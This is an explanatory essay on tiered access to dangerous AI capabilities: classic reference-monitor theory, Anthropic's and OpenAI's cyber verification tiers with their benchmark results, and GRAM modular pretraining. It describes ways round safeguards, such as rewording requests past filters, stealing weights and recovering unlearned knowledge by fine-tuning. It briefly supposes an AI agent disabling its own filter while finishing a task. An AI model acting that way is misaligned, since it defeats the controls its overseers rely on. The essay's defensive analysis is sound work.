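# Tiered Access to Dangerous AI Capabilities and the Trusted Modules That Enforce It

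## What access tiers and trusted enforcement modules are

Tiered access means giving users of the same AI system access to different capabilities, depending on who they are and what they need the system for. Developers use it for dual-use capabilities, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, especially in cybersecurity and biology. An access tier is a level of permission that determines which capabilities a user can access. It has no effect without an enforcement module, the component that applies its limits. This module can be a filter run by the provider, a switch inside the model, or isolated hardware.

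Suppose a hospital hires a penetration tester to break into its systems and report how she did it. To find out whether a published flaw in the hospital's patient-records server is a real danger there, she asks a language model for an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to get in. A criminal who plans to lock the same records and demand a ransom sends the model an identical request. If the provider refuses both, the tester writes the exploit by hand or runs out of paid hours first, and the hospital may keep running a server it wrongly believes is safe. The criminal loses the same convenience, but he can turn to a model with weaker limits. If the provider serves both, they save the same amount of work, but the criminal can use the exploit at once, while the tester's finding protects nobody until the hospital installs a fix.

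The two requests can't be told apart by their wording. They differ in the tester's identity, her contract and the list of machines the hospital has agreed to let her attack (her authorised scope), none of which the text of the request shows to the model.

### Subjects, objects and the guard at the door

Deciding who may do what on a shared machine is an old problem. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to use one computer, but no commercial system could reliably keep users out of files above their clearance. The Air Force therefore paid for separate computers, or cleared every user to the level of the most secret file on the machine. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the report of a panel the Air Force had commissioned, estimated that secure sharing might cut the cost of running the Air Force's classified systems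 by 20 to 40 percent.

The panel's terms are still used. A subject is anything that can access something, such as a user or a program that runs on a user's behalf. An object is anything that a subject can access: a file, a program, a printer, a region of memory. The policy is the set of rules on which subjects may do what to which objects, and enforcement is whatever makes the rules hold. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives the example of an airline. A reservation agent may book and cancel seats for passengers whose names he can supply, and a boarding agent may also print the passenger list for his own flights. The airline might withhold that list from the reservation agent so that a law enforcement agency's request for it goes first to the right manager.

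They picture enforcement as a wall around each object, with one door in the wall and a guard at the door. The guard needs a reliable way to tell who is asking, which is authentication, and a record of what that person may do, which is authorisation. (One word has changed its meaning since. In their paper a "capability" is an unforgeable ticket that admits its holder to an object. In the literature on AI it is an ability of the system, so the word has moved from the ticket to the thing behind the door.)

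Saltzer and Schroeder also list eight design principles, two of which apply directly to tiers. Least privilege means that every user and every program should work with the smallest set of permissions the job requires. This limits the damage from a mistake, and when someone misuses a permission, investigators have fewer programs to examine. The military rule of "need to know" is the same idea. Under this principle, the hospital's tester would get help with exploits against the hospital's servers for the length of her contract, and no special access in biology.

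The other principle, fail-safe defaults, is that a system should refuse unless a rule permits. When a mechanism that grants permission fails, it tends to lock out a legitimate user, who complains, so the fault is soon found, whereas a faulty mechanism that lists exclusions tends to let someone in, which ordinary use may never reveal. A general-purpose assistant cannot follow this principle throughout, because nobody could list every harmless thing that people will ask. Its provider has to do the reverse, answering by default and excluding the dangerous parts. Tiers restore the safer default for a few capabilities by refusing them to anyone without a grant.

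### The reference monitor and the trusted computing base

In 1972, locked rooms and coded telephone lines could keep strangers away from a computer. Anderson was more concerned with malicious users who have legitimate accounts and can run their own programs. The panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. A reference monitor has to meet three requirements.

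The monitor must always run. Any programs allowed to skip the check become part of the security apparatus and need the same scrutiny as the monitor. It must also be tamper-proof, since a check that an attacker can alter protects nothing. Finally, it must be verifiable, meaning small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise, nobody has grounds to claim that the check works in all cases or that it always runs.

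The panel assessed a commercial machine of the time, the HIS 635 with its GCOS III operating system, against these requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a simple form of reference monitoring. But programs had to call the operating system for any input or output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so the check did not always run. The operating system also failed the requirements if it was itself treated as the monitor. With its supporting software it came to 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely, and testers had broken into it several times, which showed that it could not protect itself.

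Anderson put little weight on such break-in exercises as proof of safety. A failed attempt shows only that one team, with its particular skills, did not find a flaw, so the security of the system remains unknown. The panel knew of no team that had failed. The warning also applies to language models, because developers learn much of what they know about the limits they set by paying people to try to get around them.

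The reference monitor also assumes that the system already knows who each user is, that the machine and the lines to it are physically secure, and that the hardware works. These assumptions matter for access tiers. For example, even a flawless monitor will always give a criminal a penetration tester's access if the system has him on record as one.

The monitor depends on other parts of the system. Security engineers use the term trusted computing base for all the hardware, firmware (the low-level software built into devices) and software whose failure could break the access policy. The Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), the standard by which the US military rated commercial computers, used the term for the security-relevant portions of a system. For the hospital's tester, the base would include the database that holds her tier, the code that looks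 it up, the filter that screens her requests and the operating system they all run on. It can also include tools that are no longer running, such as the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. Anderson wanted proof that the compiler had not inserted a hidden way in, or else an independent check of its output.

A component is "trusted" in this sense if its failure would break the policy, even if there is little evidence that it is trustworthy, meaning unlikely to fail. A filter that misses one dangerous request in ten is still trusted if no other safeguard would catch the requests it misses. Calling an enforcement module trusted is therefore more a warning than praise, and designers try to keep the trusted part small. In the strongest systems the Department of Defense envisioned, most components could be untrusted because the reference monitor would contain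 whatever they did.

### What changes with a language model

Anderson drew an access policy as a matrix, with subjects down the side and objects along the top. The matrix below is an invented example for a small AI service, with capabilities in place of files.

| User | Explain a published software flaw | Find unknown flaws in a program | Write a working exploit | Help with laboratory work on a dangerous pathogen |
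|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the public | Yes | No | No | No |
| Vetted penetration tester | Yes | Yes | Only against the client's systems | No |
| Vetted vaccine researcher | Yes | No | No | Only for an approved project |

For files, a table like this would be most of the design. A file has a name, a location and a clear boundary, so the monitor can find the right row and column and check whether access is allowed. Saltzer and Schroeder describe stored information as divided into non-overlapping partitions, each like a vault of diamonds in which anyone with the combination can take any diamond.

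A language model uses the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, for all its tasks, and much of what lets it explain a software flaw also helps it write the exploit. Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) observe in *No More, No Less* that providers normally serve all their users from one set of weights. Safety training and output filters leave the dangerous ability in those weights, where some prompts can still activate it.

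The table's rows still work for an AI service, since a customer can have an account and a tier like any other computer user. The columns are harder to apply. The Department of Defense required every object to carry a label that reliably shows how sensitive it is, but a model's capabilities share one set of parameters, so there is no separate object to label for each. Requests have no labels either, so the service has to judge what each one means instead of looking up a label. A programmer who asks why her code crashes on long inputs is asking for the second column, probably without knowing it, and a service that held strictly to the table would refuse to help her fix her own program. Someone who does want a forbidden column can keep rewording the request until one version gets through.

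The cell that limits exploits to the client's systems is hard to enforce, because once the tester has the exploit, it will work on any other server with the same flaw. Files are also hard to control after release. Saltzer and Schroeder called such control "putting strings on information", and in 1975 they knew of few systems that attempted it and none that did it completely. A provider can check that the tester has a client, but it has far less control over where the exploit goes next.

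Rauba and colleagues propose setting access tiers inside the model. They define privilege as the internal computation that a request can reach, so a user with less privilege gets, in effect, a weaker model. A monitor gathers signals about the request, an allocator turns them into a privilege level, and an enforcer applies that level while the model runs. This division is useful even if one doubts their enforcer, because it separates three ways a tier can fail: the signals can be wrong, the rule that acts on them can be wrong, or the limit may not hold. We don't yet know whether their limit would hold in a large commercial model. They tested it on small models, one with half a billion parameters, and they concede that adaptive prompting or further training might recover a suppressed ability.

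### Where a limit can sit, and who might attack it

Access tiers and the modules that enforce them work only if the developer controls access to the model. Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) argued that the developer of a potentially dangerous system should keep the parameters and let people use the system without handing it over, typically over the internet. The developer can then restrict what users do and stop them from altering the system to remove the restrictions. Access tiers build on this by giving different users different levels of access. A developer can't enforce tiers on an open-weight model, because anyone can download, run and alter its parameters.

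An access limit can be placed around the model, inside it or in the hardware beneath it. A limit around the model consists of ordinary software that looks up the user's tier and a classifier, a second model that judges whether a request or an answer falls in a restricted category. The provider can adjust both quickly without retraining the main model, but a classifier is usually a neural network too, and nobody can analyse a neural network as completely as the reference monitor requires. A limit inside the model changes its capability profile, the set of capabilities that one configuration has. Hardware beneath the model can shield the model and its checks from whoever runs the machine, and some chips can also sign a statement of which code they are running, which a remote party can check.

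How well each safeguard works depends on the attacker. An outsider with no special permission mostly faces the software around the model, and has to get past it from the lowest tier or take over the account of someone in a higher one. If he steals the model's parameters, he can run the model without that software. Only limits inside the model remain, and he can try to remove them by training the model further.

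A vetted user who abuses his access is a modern example of Anderson's malicious user. He passes the identity check honestly, then exceeds his authorised scope or sells what he obtains. Secure hardware does not stop him, because the machine is running exactly the code it should. The remaining safeguards are the narrow scope of his tier and the record of what he did with it. The need for such a record is one reason the Department of Defense asked for audit logs that nobody could alter or destroy.

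The machine's operator may be a cloud company, a customer that runs the model on its own premises or an employee of the provider. An operator with full control can switch off the surrounding software, set an internal switch to its highest level or copy the parameters. Isolated hardware is the only kind of enforcement designed to resist such an operator. Anderson similarly worried that the people who build and maintain a system could leave a trap door in it for later use. The panel proposed gathering the security functions into a few program modules and having fully cleared staff write them in a secure environment.

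The last possible attacker is the model itself. Anderson allowed for things that are both subjects and objects, as a language model now is. It is an object when a user draws on its abilities, and a subject when it works as an agent that runs programs and uses tools on the user's behalf. Whatever the model's motives, an agent whose permissions extend to the computer running the filter can disable the filter, and may do so while looking for ways to finish a task. Computers in the 1970s had a similar problem, since the supervisor program that kept users apart sat in the same memory as the users' own programs. Saltzer and Schroeder explain that the hardware that isolated the users from one another also isolated the supervisor from all of them.

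## The case for vetting users and adjusting filters

Anthropic and OpenAI put most of their limits around the model. They screen the public's requests strictly and relax the screening for customers who show who they are and what work they do. In its simplest form, this approach needs only one capable model, which both the hospital's penetration tester and the ransomware criminal would use. The tester would get more from it because of what the provider knows about her.

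The argument for vetting users starts from the ambiguity of cyber requests, which OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) also gives as a reason for vetting. Anthropic errs on the side of refusal. According to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), its generally available models block most cyber work, and the company is still trying to make its filters block fewer harmless coding requests by mistake.

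Evžen Wybitul's *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) turns this into a general proposal. A system that judges only content will refuse some legitimate users and serve some dangerous ones, and Wybitul argues that it can avoid both errors only by learning something about the user. In his scheme, a classifier assigns the model's output to a risk category, such as advanced virology, and the system releases the output only if the user has verified credentials for that category. The paper doesn't establish what its title claims, since it leaves open how to verify people and where to draw the categories. But separating the two checks is useful because the classifier only has to recognise the subject, which is usually easier than recognising a motive.

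Vetting users can let a provider answer requests it would otherwise have to refuse. Let *p* be the share of people making a certain request who mean harm, *H* the harm done by answering one of them, and *B* the benefit of answering anyone else. Answering is better than refusing when *pH* is smaller than (1 − *p*)*B*, that is, when the odds *p*/(1 − *p*) are below *B*/*H*. Suppose, for illustration, that a harmful answer does 100 times as much damage as a helpful one does good, so the odds must be below 1 to 100. If one criminal makes the request for every 49 honest users, the provider should refuse everyone. If vetting stops nine in ten criminals and admits every honest user, the odds fall to 1 to 490, and the provider should answer everyone who passes. A filter that reads only the requests could not achieve this when criminals and honest users send identical ones.

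By the same inequality, if the harm were 10,000 times the benefit, odds of 1 to 490 would be far too high, and vetting would have to be about 20 times better before the provider could answer. So even a developer who accepts the case for vetting has reason to withhold some help from everyone, and to ask for more evidence as the potential harm grows.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, predicted that many other developers would have models as capable as Anthropic's best within 6 to 12 months, and might release them without safeguards against misuse. OpenAI had made a similar point about open-weight models in February. If the companies are right, a provider that refuses everyone only delays attackers until they can get the capability elsewhere, while defenders lose months they could have spent fixing software. Many defenders were already running into high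 refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

### Anthropic's three tiers

Among Anthropic's Claude models, the Mythos line is the most capable in cybersecurity, and the Opus and Sonnet lines are sold more widely. Until October 2026 the company ran two access programmes. Project Glasswing, which began in April, gave access to Mythos to organisations that secure critical software. The original Cyber Verification Program, which Anthropic described in *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*, was free and relaxed the filters on Opus and Sonnet only. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that the company merged the two on 6 October into a single programme with three tiers.

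All three tiers include the same models, but higher tiers have looser safeguards. The terms below come from *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic's guide for applicants.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, detecting attacks, checking whether reported flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, simulated attacks, writing exploits and other attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques |
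| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Individuals applying for Defense Access show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. Both describe their security work and attest to some basic account security. These checks establish that the applicant exists and is willing to be identified, which should deter casual criminals more than patient ones.

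Red Team Access requires evidence that the applicant already attacks systems professionally. A testing firm can provide any one of the following in its own name: an accreditation, full membership of FIRST (an international association of security response teams), authority to issue entries in CVE (the public catalogue of software flaws), or a recent credit for finding a flaw listed there. A firm with none of these needs a registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a redacted contract, report or client reference from the past 12 months. A company's own red team, the staff who attack its systems to test them, must document the company's security programme and name its leader. It must also confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and provide proof of its skill, such as certificates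 or published research. Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee approval.

An applicant for Specialized Access must show that it has permission to test systems of this kind and must list the tasks it cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government. Anthropic considers Defense Access sufficient for most operators of critical infrastructure, so running a power grid doesn't by itself qualify an applicant. Existing Glasswing members move to this tier without a new review for the models they already use, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders*.

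If the hospital's penetration tester works alone and applies as an individual, she can get only Defense Access, which lets her check whether the flaw in the patient-records server is real. Writing an exploit for it requires the next tier. She could set up a company, and a recent CVE credit in the company's name might be enough to qualify, but without such proof she would need a second certified tester. Even then, her approval would cover only work on her own systems. Work for a client needs a separate approval, normally as a managed service in which her staff operate the model and the hospital receives only a finished report. The programme therefore suits established firms better than a tester working alone, even though she needs the exploit as much as they do.

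In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a service until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. The last ban does not stop users who hide their purpose. In the Red Team tier, filters still block, in real time, the deployment of ransomware and tests of high-risk safety systems. The programme changes only the cyber safeguards, so even a customer with Specialized Access is still subject to the ordinary biology filters, as least privilege requires.

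Anthropic has already added Mythos 5.2 to every tier, and from 15 December 2026 it will require stronger login methods for Defense Access. Reviews for the Red Team tier are taking longer than the two-week target because demand is high. The company can withdraw a customer's access at any time.

### What the filters stop at each tier

Anthropic tested the tiers with Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, a benchmark of multi-stage cyber operations. The model attempted 10 challenges five times each, for a total of 50 trials per safeguard configuration. The figures for trials without safeguards come from ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026), and the others come from Help Net Security.

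| Configuration | Trials that the filters blocked | Trials that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No programme access | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50, at some point | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |
| No safeguards | None | 67.6% |

The 34 successes under Red Team Access are 68 percent of the trials, almost the same as the 67.6 percent without safeguards, but the match is less precise than it looks. No number of successes in 50 trials gives 67.6 percent, so Anthropic must have used a different number of trials or a different way of scoring for the configuration without safeguards. Even if the 50 trials under Red Team Access were independent, the result would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 54 and 79 percent, and five attempts at the same challenge are not fully independent.

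The better evidence is that the filters never blocked a Red Team user on this benchmark. A criminal who had passed the review or taken over an approved account would have had the model's full help on every challenge. The filters that remain in that tier cover ransomware and safety systems, and evidently none of the 10 challenges triggered them. So the upper tier depends on vetting, at least for operations like those in the test, and the filters matter mainly for people who have not passed it. Anthropic is more optimistic and says the same results give it confidence that it can safely share advanced cyber skills with more defenders.

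That conclusion fits Defense Access better. There the filters stopped 46 of the 50 operations, so a dishonest customer who got through the lighter review would still have had trouble running a whole attack. The count does not show how far each operation got before it was blocked, and a person who chose requests carefully might do better than a model working straight through a challenge. But Anthropic has at least paired the weaker identity check with a stronger filter.

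### OpenAI trains a second model

OpenAI began with a similar approach. On 5 February 2026 it launched a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most capable model for cybersecurity. Classifiers monitored everyone's traffic for suspicious activity, and verified users could do riskier work with less interference. Security teams that needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only programme.

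By May the company had three levels of access for its next generation of models. C# Corner's *OpenAI Unveils “Daybreak”* describes them as the ordinary GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, the same model with safeguards adapted to the work of verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for specialised jobs such as penetration testing.

In August, OpenAI reorganised the programme, now called Daybreak, into two tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) recommends Daybreak Blue for most defenders. This tier gives them general-purpose models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, for work such as code review and malware analysis. Daybreak Red gives approved users a model specially trained for cybersecurity. The first such model is GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built on Sol. Both tiers are open to approved individuals as well as organisations, so the hospital's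 tester could apply for Red in her own name.

It is less clear whether Blue keeps the filters. In its announcement, OpenAI promises safeguards "tailored to authorized defensive security work" but later states that Blue removes the system-level guardrails, the screening software around the model. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* describes Blue as retaining system-level safeguards. Either way, OpenAI tested how often its models complied with requests for advanced attack techniques, and the results show that the filters were not the main obstacle to offensive work.

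| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Moving from ordinary access to Blue raised the figure by half a percentage point. Sol had learned in training to refuse such requests, and it kept refusing them when the outer filters no longer blocked them. Keeping one model and loosening its filters therefore works only if the model complies with the requests that the filters let through. Claude Opus 5.5 evidently did comply on CyScenarioBench, where it succeeded in two thirds of the trials once the blocks were removed. OpenAI had to train a second model for the work that Sol refuses.

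The test measures whether a model complies, not how good its help is. GPT-5.6-Cyber had mixed results on ability. It was better than Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits and at judging how serious a newly found flaw was. But it did worse on a test of finding and reporting flaws, apparently because it sometimes wrote shorter reports, and Sol scored higher on a harder exploit test under the standard step limit. Defenders who mostly look for bugs in their own code had little reason to apply for Red.

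GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI introduced on 5 November 2026 in *GPT‑6 Cyber*, is a larger step. It is a version of the company's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, trained further to find and exploit vulnerabilities and to stay within the scope its users set. This training made the model more capable as well as more willing, since it outperformed Astra on most cyber tasks, including those that Astra attempted without refusing, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026).

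A Russian-language report, kv.by's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber*, gives figures for both. In a test of finding flaws in web applications without seeing their source code, GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3 percent and Astra 32 percent, a moderate difference in ability. On RemoteExploitBench, which requires working exploits for known flaws in widely used software, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95 percent of the tasks, while Astra under Daybreak Blue refused every one, so the result doesn't measure Astra's ability to write those exploits.

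Access is easier to control when a capability is in a separate model. Anderson's monitor needed objects with clear boundaries, and GPT-5.6-Cyber is one, unlike the abilities inside a single model. It has its own model name, and customers need separate approval to use it, as OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* explains. Ordinary software can check whether an account may call that name without interpreting requests, so the line between Blue and Red doesn't depend on a classifier's judgement.

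But the model inside the tier is more dangerous. Someone who steals an ordinary model's parameters still has to get past the refusals it learned in training, whereas the developer has already trained the specialised model to comply. The provider also still has to judge individual requests from users it has admitted to the tier. OpenAI runs checks to block high-risk assistance in GPT-6 Cyber and monitors for actions outside the user's authorisation. It rates the model Critical for cybersecurity, one level above the High rating it gave GPT-5.6-Cyber in August, so a mistaken approval could now do more damage than it could three months earlier. OpenAI has started with selected Red customers and plans to extend access to all Red customers.

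### Selling the result instead of the model

Both companies also serve customers who never pass a cyber review of their own. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access is riskiest because a malicious user can steer the model towards something harmful. A customer who receives only a patch or a security alert is much less able to do so. Anthropic's Claude Security, for example, runs Mythos 5 over a customer's own code and returns a list of flaws, each with a rating and a suggested fix, but the customer cannot ask the model for an exploit.

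Deciding in advance what kinds of output are allowed gives the provider tighter control than any filter on free conversation. It restores the fail-safe default of blocking everything not explicitly allowed, which a general assistant has to give up. The remaining danger is that an accurate description of a flaw also helps attackers, so the provider must make sure that the code belongs to the customer who submits it.

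Anthropic applies the same reasoning to firms that build products on its models. A firm in the Cyber Verification Program can apply to offer a defensive product if the product's users can neither direct the model nor see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts. According to *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, OpenAI lets approved partners use both Blue and Red models in security products and managed services. In such arrangements the partner does some of the vetting, and the provider has to trust the partner's judgement about customers the provider may never meet.

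### The same idea in biology

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, published a framework for managed access to biological AI tools in January 2026. It has the same basic parts as a cyber programme. A developer first decides how risky a tool is, then verifies that each applicant meets the criteria for a legitimate user. OpenAI has also brought the approach to the life sciences, with an access programme and a model called GPT-Rosalind.

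Starting from the tool's risk makes sense in biology, where many systems do one narrow job, such as predicting the shape of a protein. Most of them could stay open to everyone, and a developer could require paperwork only for the few that would help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. Users are also easier to check in biology than in cybersecurity. The vaccine researcher in the earlier table would normally have an employer, a laboratory and an approved project that a provider could ask about, while a good bug hunter may have only a pseudonym and a list of past finds.

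The difficulty is the size of *H*. A software company can often fix a flaw within days of learning about it, and the exploit then stops working wherever people install the fix. An outbreak has no comparable remedy, and a single mistaken approval might start one. If one bad user can do thousands of times more harm than in cybersecurity, vetting must be better by a similar factor to satisfy the inequality, and checking a photo ID and a description of the user's work will not achieve that. For the most dangerous requests, developers may have to keep refusing even people with good credentials.

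### What the defenders have found

Most of the evidence that vetted access helps defenders comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started with about 50 partners in April 2026. By 2 June, the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers.

The October figures are much larger. Partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 between April and October. More than 33,000 of these are rated high or critical. Several partners told Anthropic that the models had saved them months or years of work.

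The partners' total comes from 33 survey reports, and the organisations did not all classify their findings the same way. Anthropic expects the real impact to be at least five times greater. There were about 200 partners by June, so 33 reports would represent roughly a sixth of them, and the estimate is plausible if the others found about as much. They may have found less, since organisations with impressive results have more reason to fill in a survey.

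It is also unclear how much of this the partners owe to their special access. Anthropic lets anyone use its public models to look for flaws in source code they own, and nobody has reported how many of the 129,000 flaws those models would have found. Firefox is a partial comparison. Its developers had already hardened the browser with several generations of AI models when OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 more high-severity flaws. Stronger models therefore seem to find flaws that weaker ones miss, even in code that people have searched repeatedly. But OpenAI's own staff did that work, so it is little evidence about whether the company can safely give outsiders access to the model.

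Anthropic acknowledged in June that the bottleneck had moved from finding vulnerabilities to verifying, disclosing and patching them. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports just over 9,300 patches by October, about 7 percent of the flaws counted. The true share is probably higher, since more than half of the organisations gave no figure for patches, often because repairs were still under way. Anthropic's forecast in June implied that other developers would have comparable models between December 2026 and June 2027. The head start that justifies the programme most helps organisations that install their fixes before then.

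## The case for building the limits into the model

A filter can block a dangerous answer, but the model behind it can still produce one, so anyone who words a request to get past the filter has the whole capability. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes instead giving lower-tier users a model that lacks the capability. Even if the ransomware criminal tricked such a model into cooperating, it would write a poor exploit.

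OpenAI's separate cyber models don't meet this standard, because the ordinary model keeps considerable skill of its own behind its learned refusals.

### Filtering the data and unlearning

The most direct way to keep a capability out of a model is to filter its training data. For example, a developer can remove virology papers so the model never learns from them. Roland and colleagues treat data filtering as the gold standard because it is hard to add the missing knowledge later.

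Filtering dangerous text out of the training data gives each model one fixed set of capabilities. A developer who wants one version for a biosecurity laboratory and another for the public has to train two models, which Anthropic considers prohibitively expensive for the largest models. Someone also has to decide which documents are dangerous. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) points out that the developer must either leave some dangerous text in or remove text the model needs for other work.

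Unlearning takes less compute because it starts from a finished model and trains it a little more to remove knowledge of the forbidden domain. MaxEnt, the version that Roland and colleagues tested, makes the model's predictions as uncertain as possible on text from that domain while preserving its performance elsewhere. But most of the knowledge returns after fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. Unlearning therefore seems to suppress the knowledge while leaving it in the model, which is the fault that critics find with filters.

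### How GRAM works

Roland and colleagues developed gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) to get the effect of several filtered models from one training run. During training, a developer repeatedly computes a gradient, which shows how each weight should change to reduce the model's errors. Gradient routing updates different weights depending on the data. Shilov and colleagues had used it to confine knowledge of one dangerous domain to a reserved set of weights that the developer could later erase. GRAM reserves a separate set for each of several domains, and the provider can turn each set on or off for each user.

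Language models of the usual kind consist of a stack of layers, each of which contains a block of artificial neurons called an MLP. GRAM keeps a large MLP as the core and places a smaller one beside it for each restricted domain. With the four domains in the main experiment, the block computes

output = core(*h*) + *m*₁ · virology(*h*) + *m*₂ · cybersecurity(*h*) + *m*₃ · nuclear(*h*) + *m*₄ · Lisp(*h*)

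Here *h* is what the block receives from the rest of the model, and each *m* is 1 when its module is on and 0 when it is off. The core is always on. Lisp, a fairly rare programming language, stands in for a company's private code.

Each batch of training text has a label. For a batch of virology papers, the core and the virology module both take part in the computation. The update always changes the virology module but changes the core only half the time, and the other three modules are not used or changed. For a batch of general text, the core is always trained, and a fifth of the time one randomly chosen module is trained with it. If the modules were never trained on general text, the model's general performance would suffer whenever one was on.

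When a user sends a request, the provider looks up the user's capability profile and runs the core with only the permitted modules. Nothing in the prompt can turn a module on. Some large models, called mixtures of experts, also contain separate modules, but they learn which ones to use for each piece of text. In GRAM, the provider makes that choice.

### Sixteen profiles from one training run

Each of the four modules can be turned on or off independently, which gives 16 capability profiles. The vaccine researcher in the earlier table would get the core with virology, the penetration tester the core with cybersecurity, and the public the core alone. Data filtering would need 16 training runs to supply them all. Roland and colleagues claim only a fivefold saving because their main comparison covers five profiles, the core alone and the core with each single module. A fifth module would double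 the number of profiles to 32.

These combinations are useful only if the modules work together. Virology performance stayed about the same when all four modules were on, even though the model had never trained in that configuration. The main alternative trains a model on general text, freezes it, and then trains a small add-on called a LoRA adapter for each domain. It matched GRAM with one adapter active but generally got worse with several. It is reasonable to infer that pairs and triples of modules work too, but the published comparisons cover only six of the 16 profiles (none, each alone, and all four).

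The provider can also turn a module partly on by setting its *m* between 0 and 1. As *m* increased, performance in the module's domain improved smoothly while general performance stayed the same. A provider could use this to give a new customer partial access, though nobody has shown what a half-active virology module would let a person do.

### What the experiments found

The experiments measure how well a model predicts text, through a quantity called loss that is lower when the predictions are better. Raw differences in loss are hard to compare across subjects, because a small improvement late in training can take a great deal of computing. Roland and colleagues therefore convert each loss into a compute ratio:

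compute ratio = training the ordinary model needed to reach this loss ÷ training the ordinary model received in full

The ordinary model has the standard design and trains on all the data. If a restricted model predicts virology papers as well as the ordinary model did 60 percent of the way through training, the restricted model's ratio for virology is 0.6. The ratio should be about 1 for a permitted domain and ideally 0 for a removed one.

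The first experiment used Simple Stories, a collection of about 2 million computer-generated children's stories on 48 topics. Four topics, including alien encounters and deadlines, represented restricted capabilities. The team trained three 26-million-parameter models with each method, then tried to recover the missing topics by fine-tuning on 128 text samples from each topic.

| Method | General stories | Permitted topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
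|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning (MaxEnt) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The score of 0.77 for a removed topic is close to the 0.78 that the filtered models scored on stories they had never seen. A story about aliens shares most of its grammar and vocabulary with other stories, so the realistic target is the filtered models' score, not zero. The effect of removing a topic is easier to see in the samples. Given an opening in which a boy hears a strange whirring outside his home, the GRAM model with the alien module on continued with a small, glowing alien. With the module off, it wrote about tiny robots working in the fields.

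Unlearning clearly failed, because fine-tuning restored the removed topics almost to the ordinary model's level. The same experiment shows why GRAM lets some restricted data change the core. When none of the restricted data changed the core, permitted topics scored 0.88 and removed topics 0.69. When all of it did, the scores rose to 1.04 and 0.89. A developer therefore has to balance how well the model serves vetted users against how thoroughly the capability is removed for everyone else.

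The second experiment used real subject areas and models with 800 million parameters. The core learned from 16 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of educational web pages, ordinary code and general scientific papers. Each of the four restricted domains had 40 million tokens, so together they equaled 1 percent of the core's total. Including general papers in the core was sensible, since a model might otherwise have scored poorly on virology only because it hadn't been trained on the format of scientific papers.

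GRAM performed nearly as well as data filtering on general text, permitted domains and removed domains, using a fifth of the training compute. To test whether the removed knowledge could be recovered, the team fine-tuned each model on 512 sequences (about half a million tokens) from each removed domain and kept the best result from up to 200 passes. GRAM resisted recovery about as well as filtering did, while unlearning again lost most of its effect. The LoRA adapters performed about as well as GRAM here, so the case for GRAM depends more on how it combines modules and handles missing labels.

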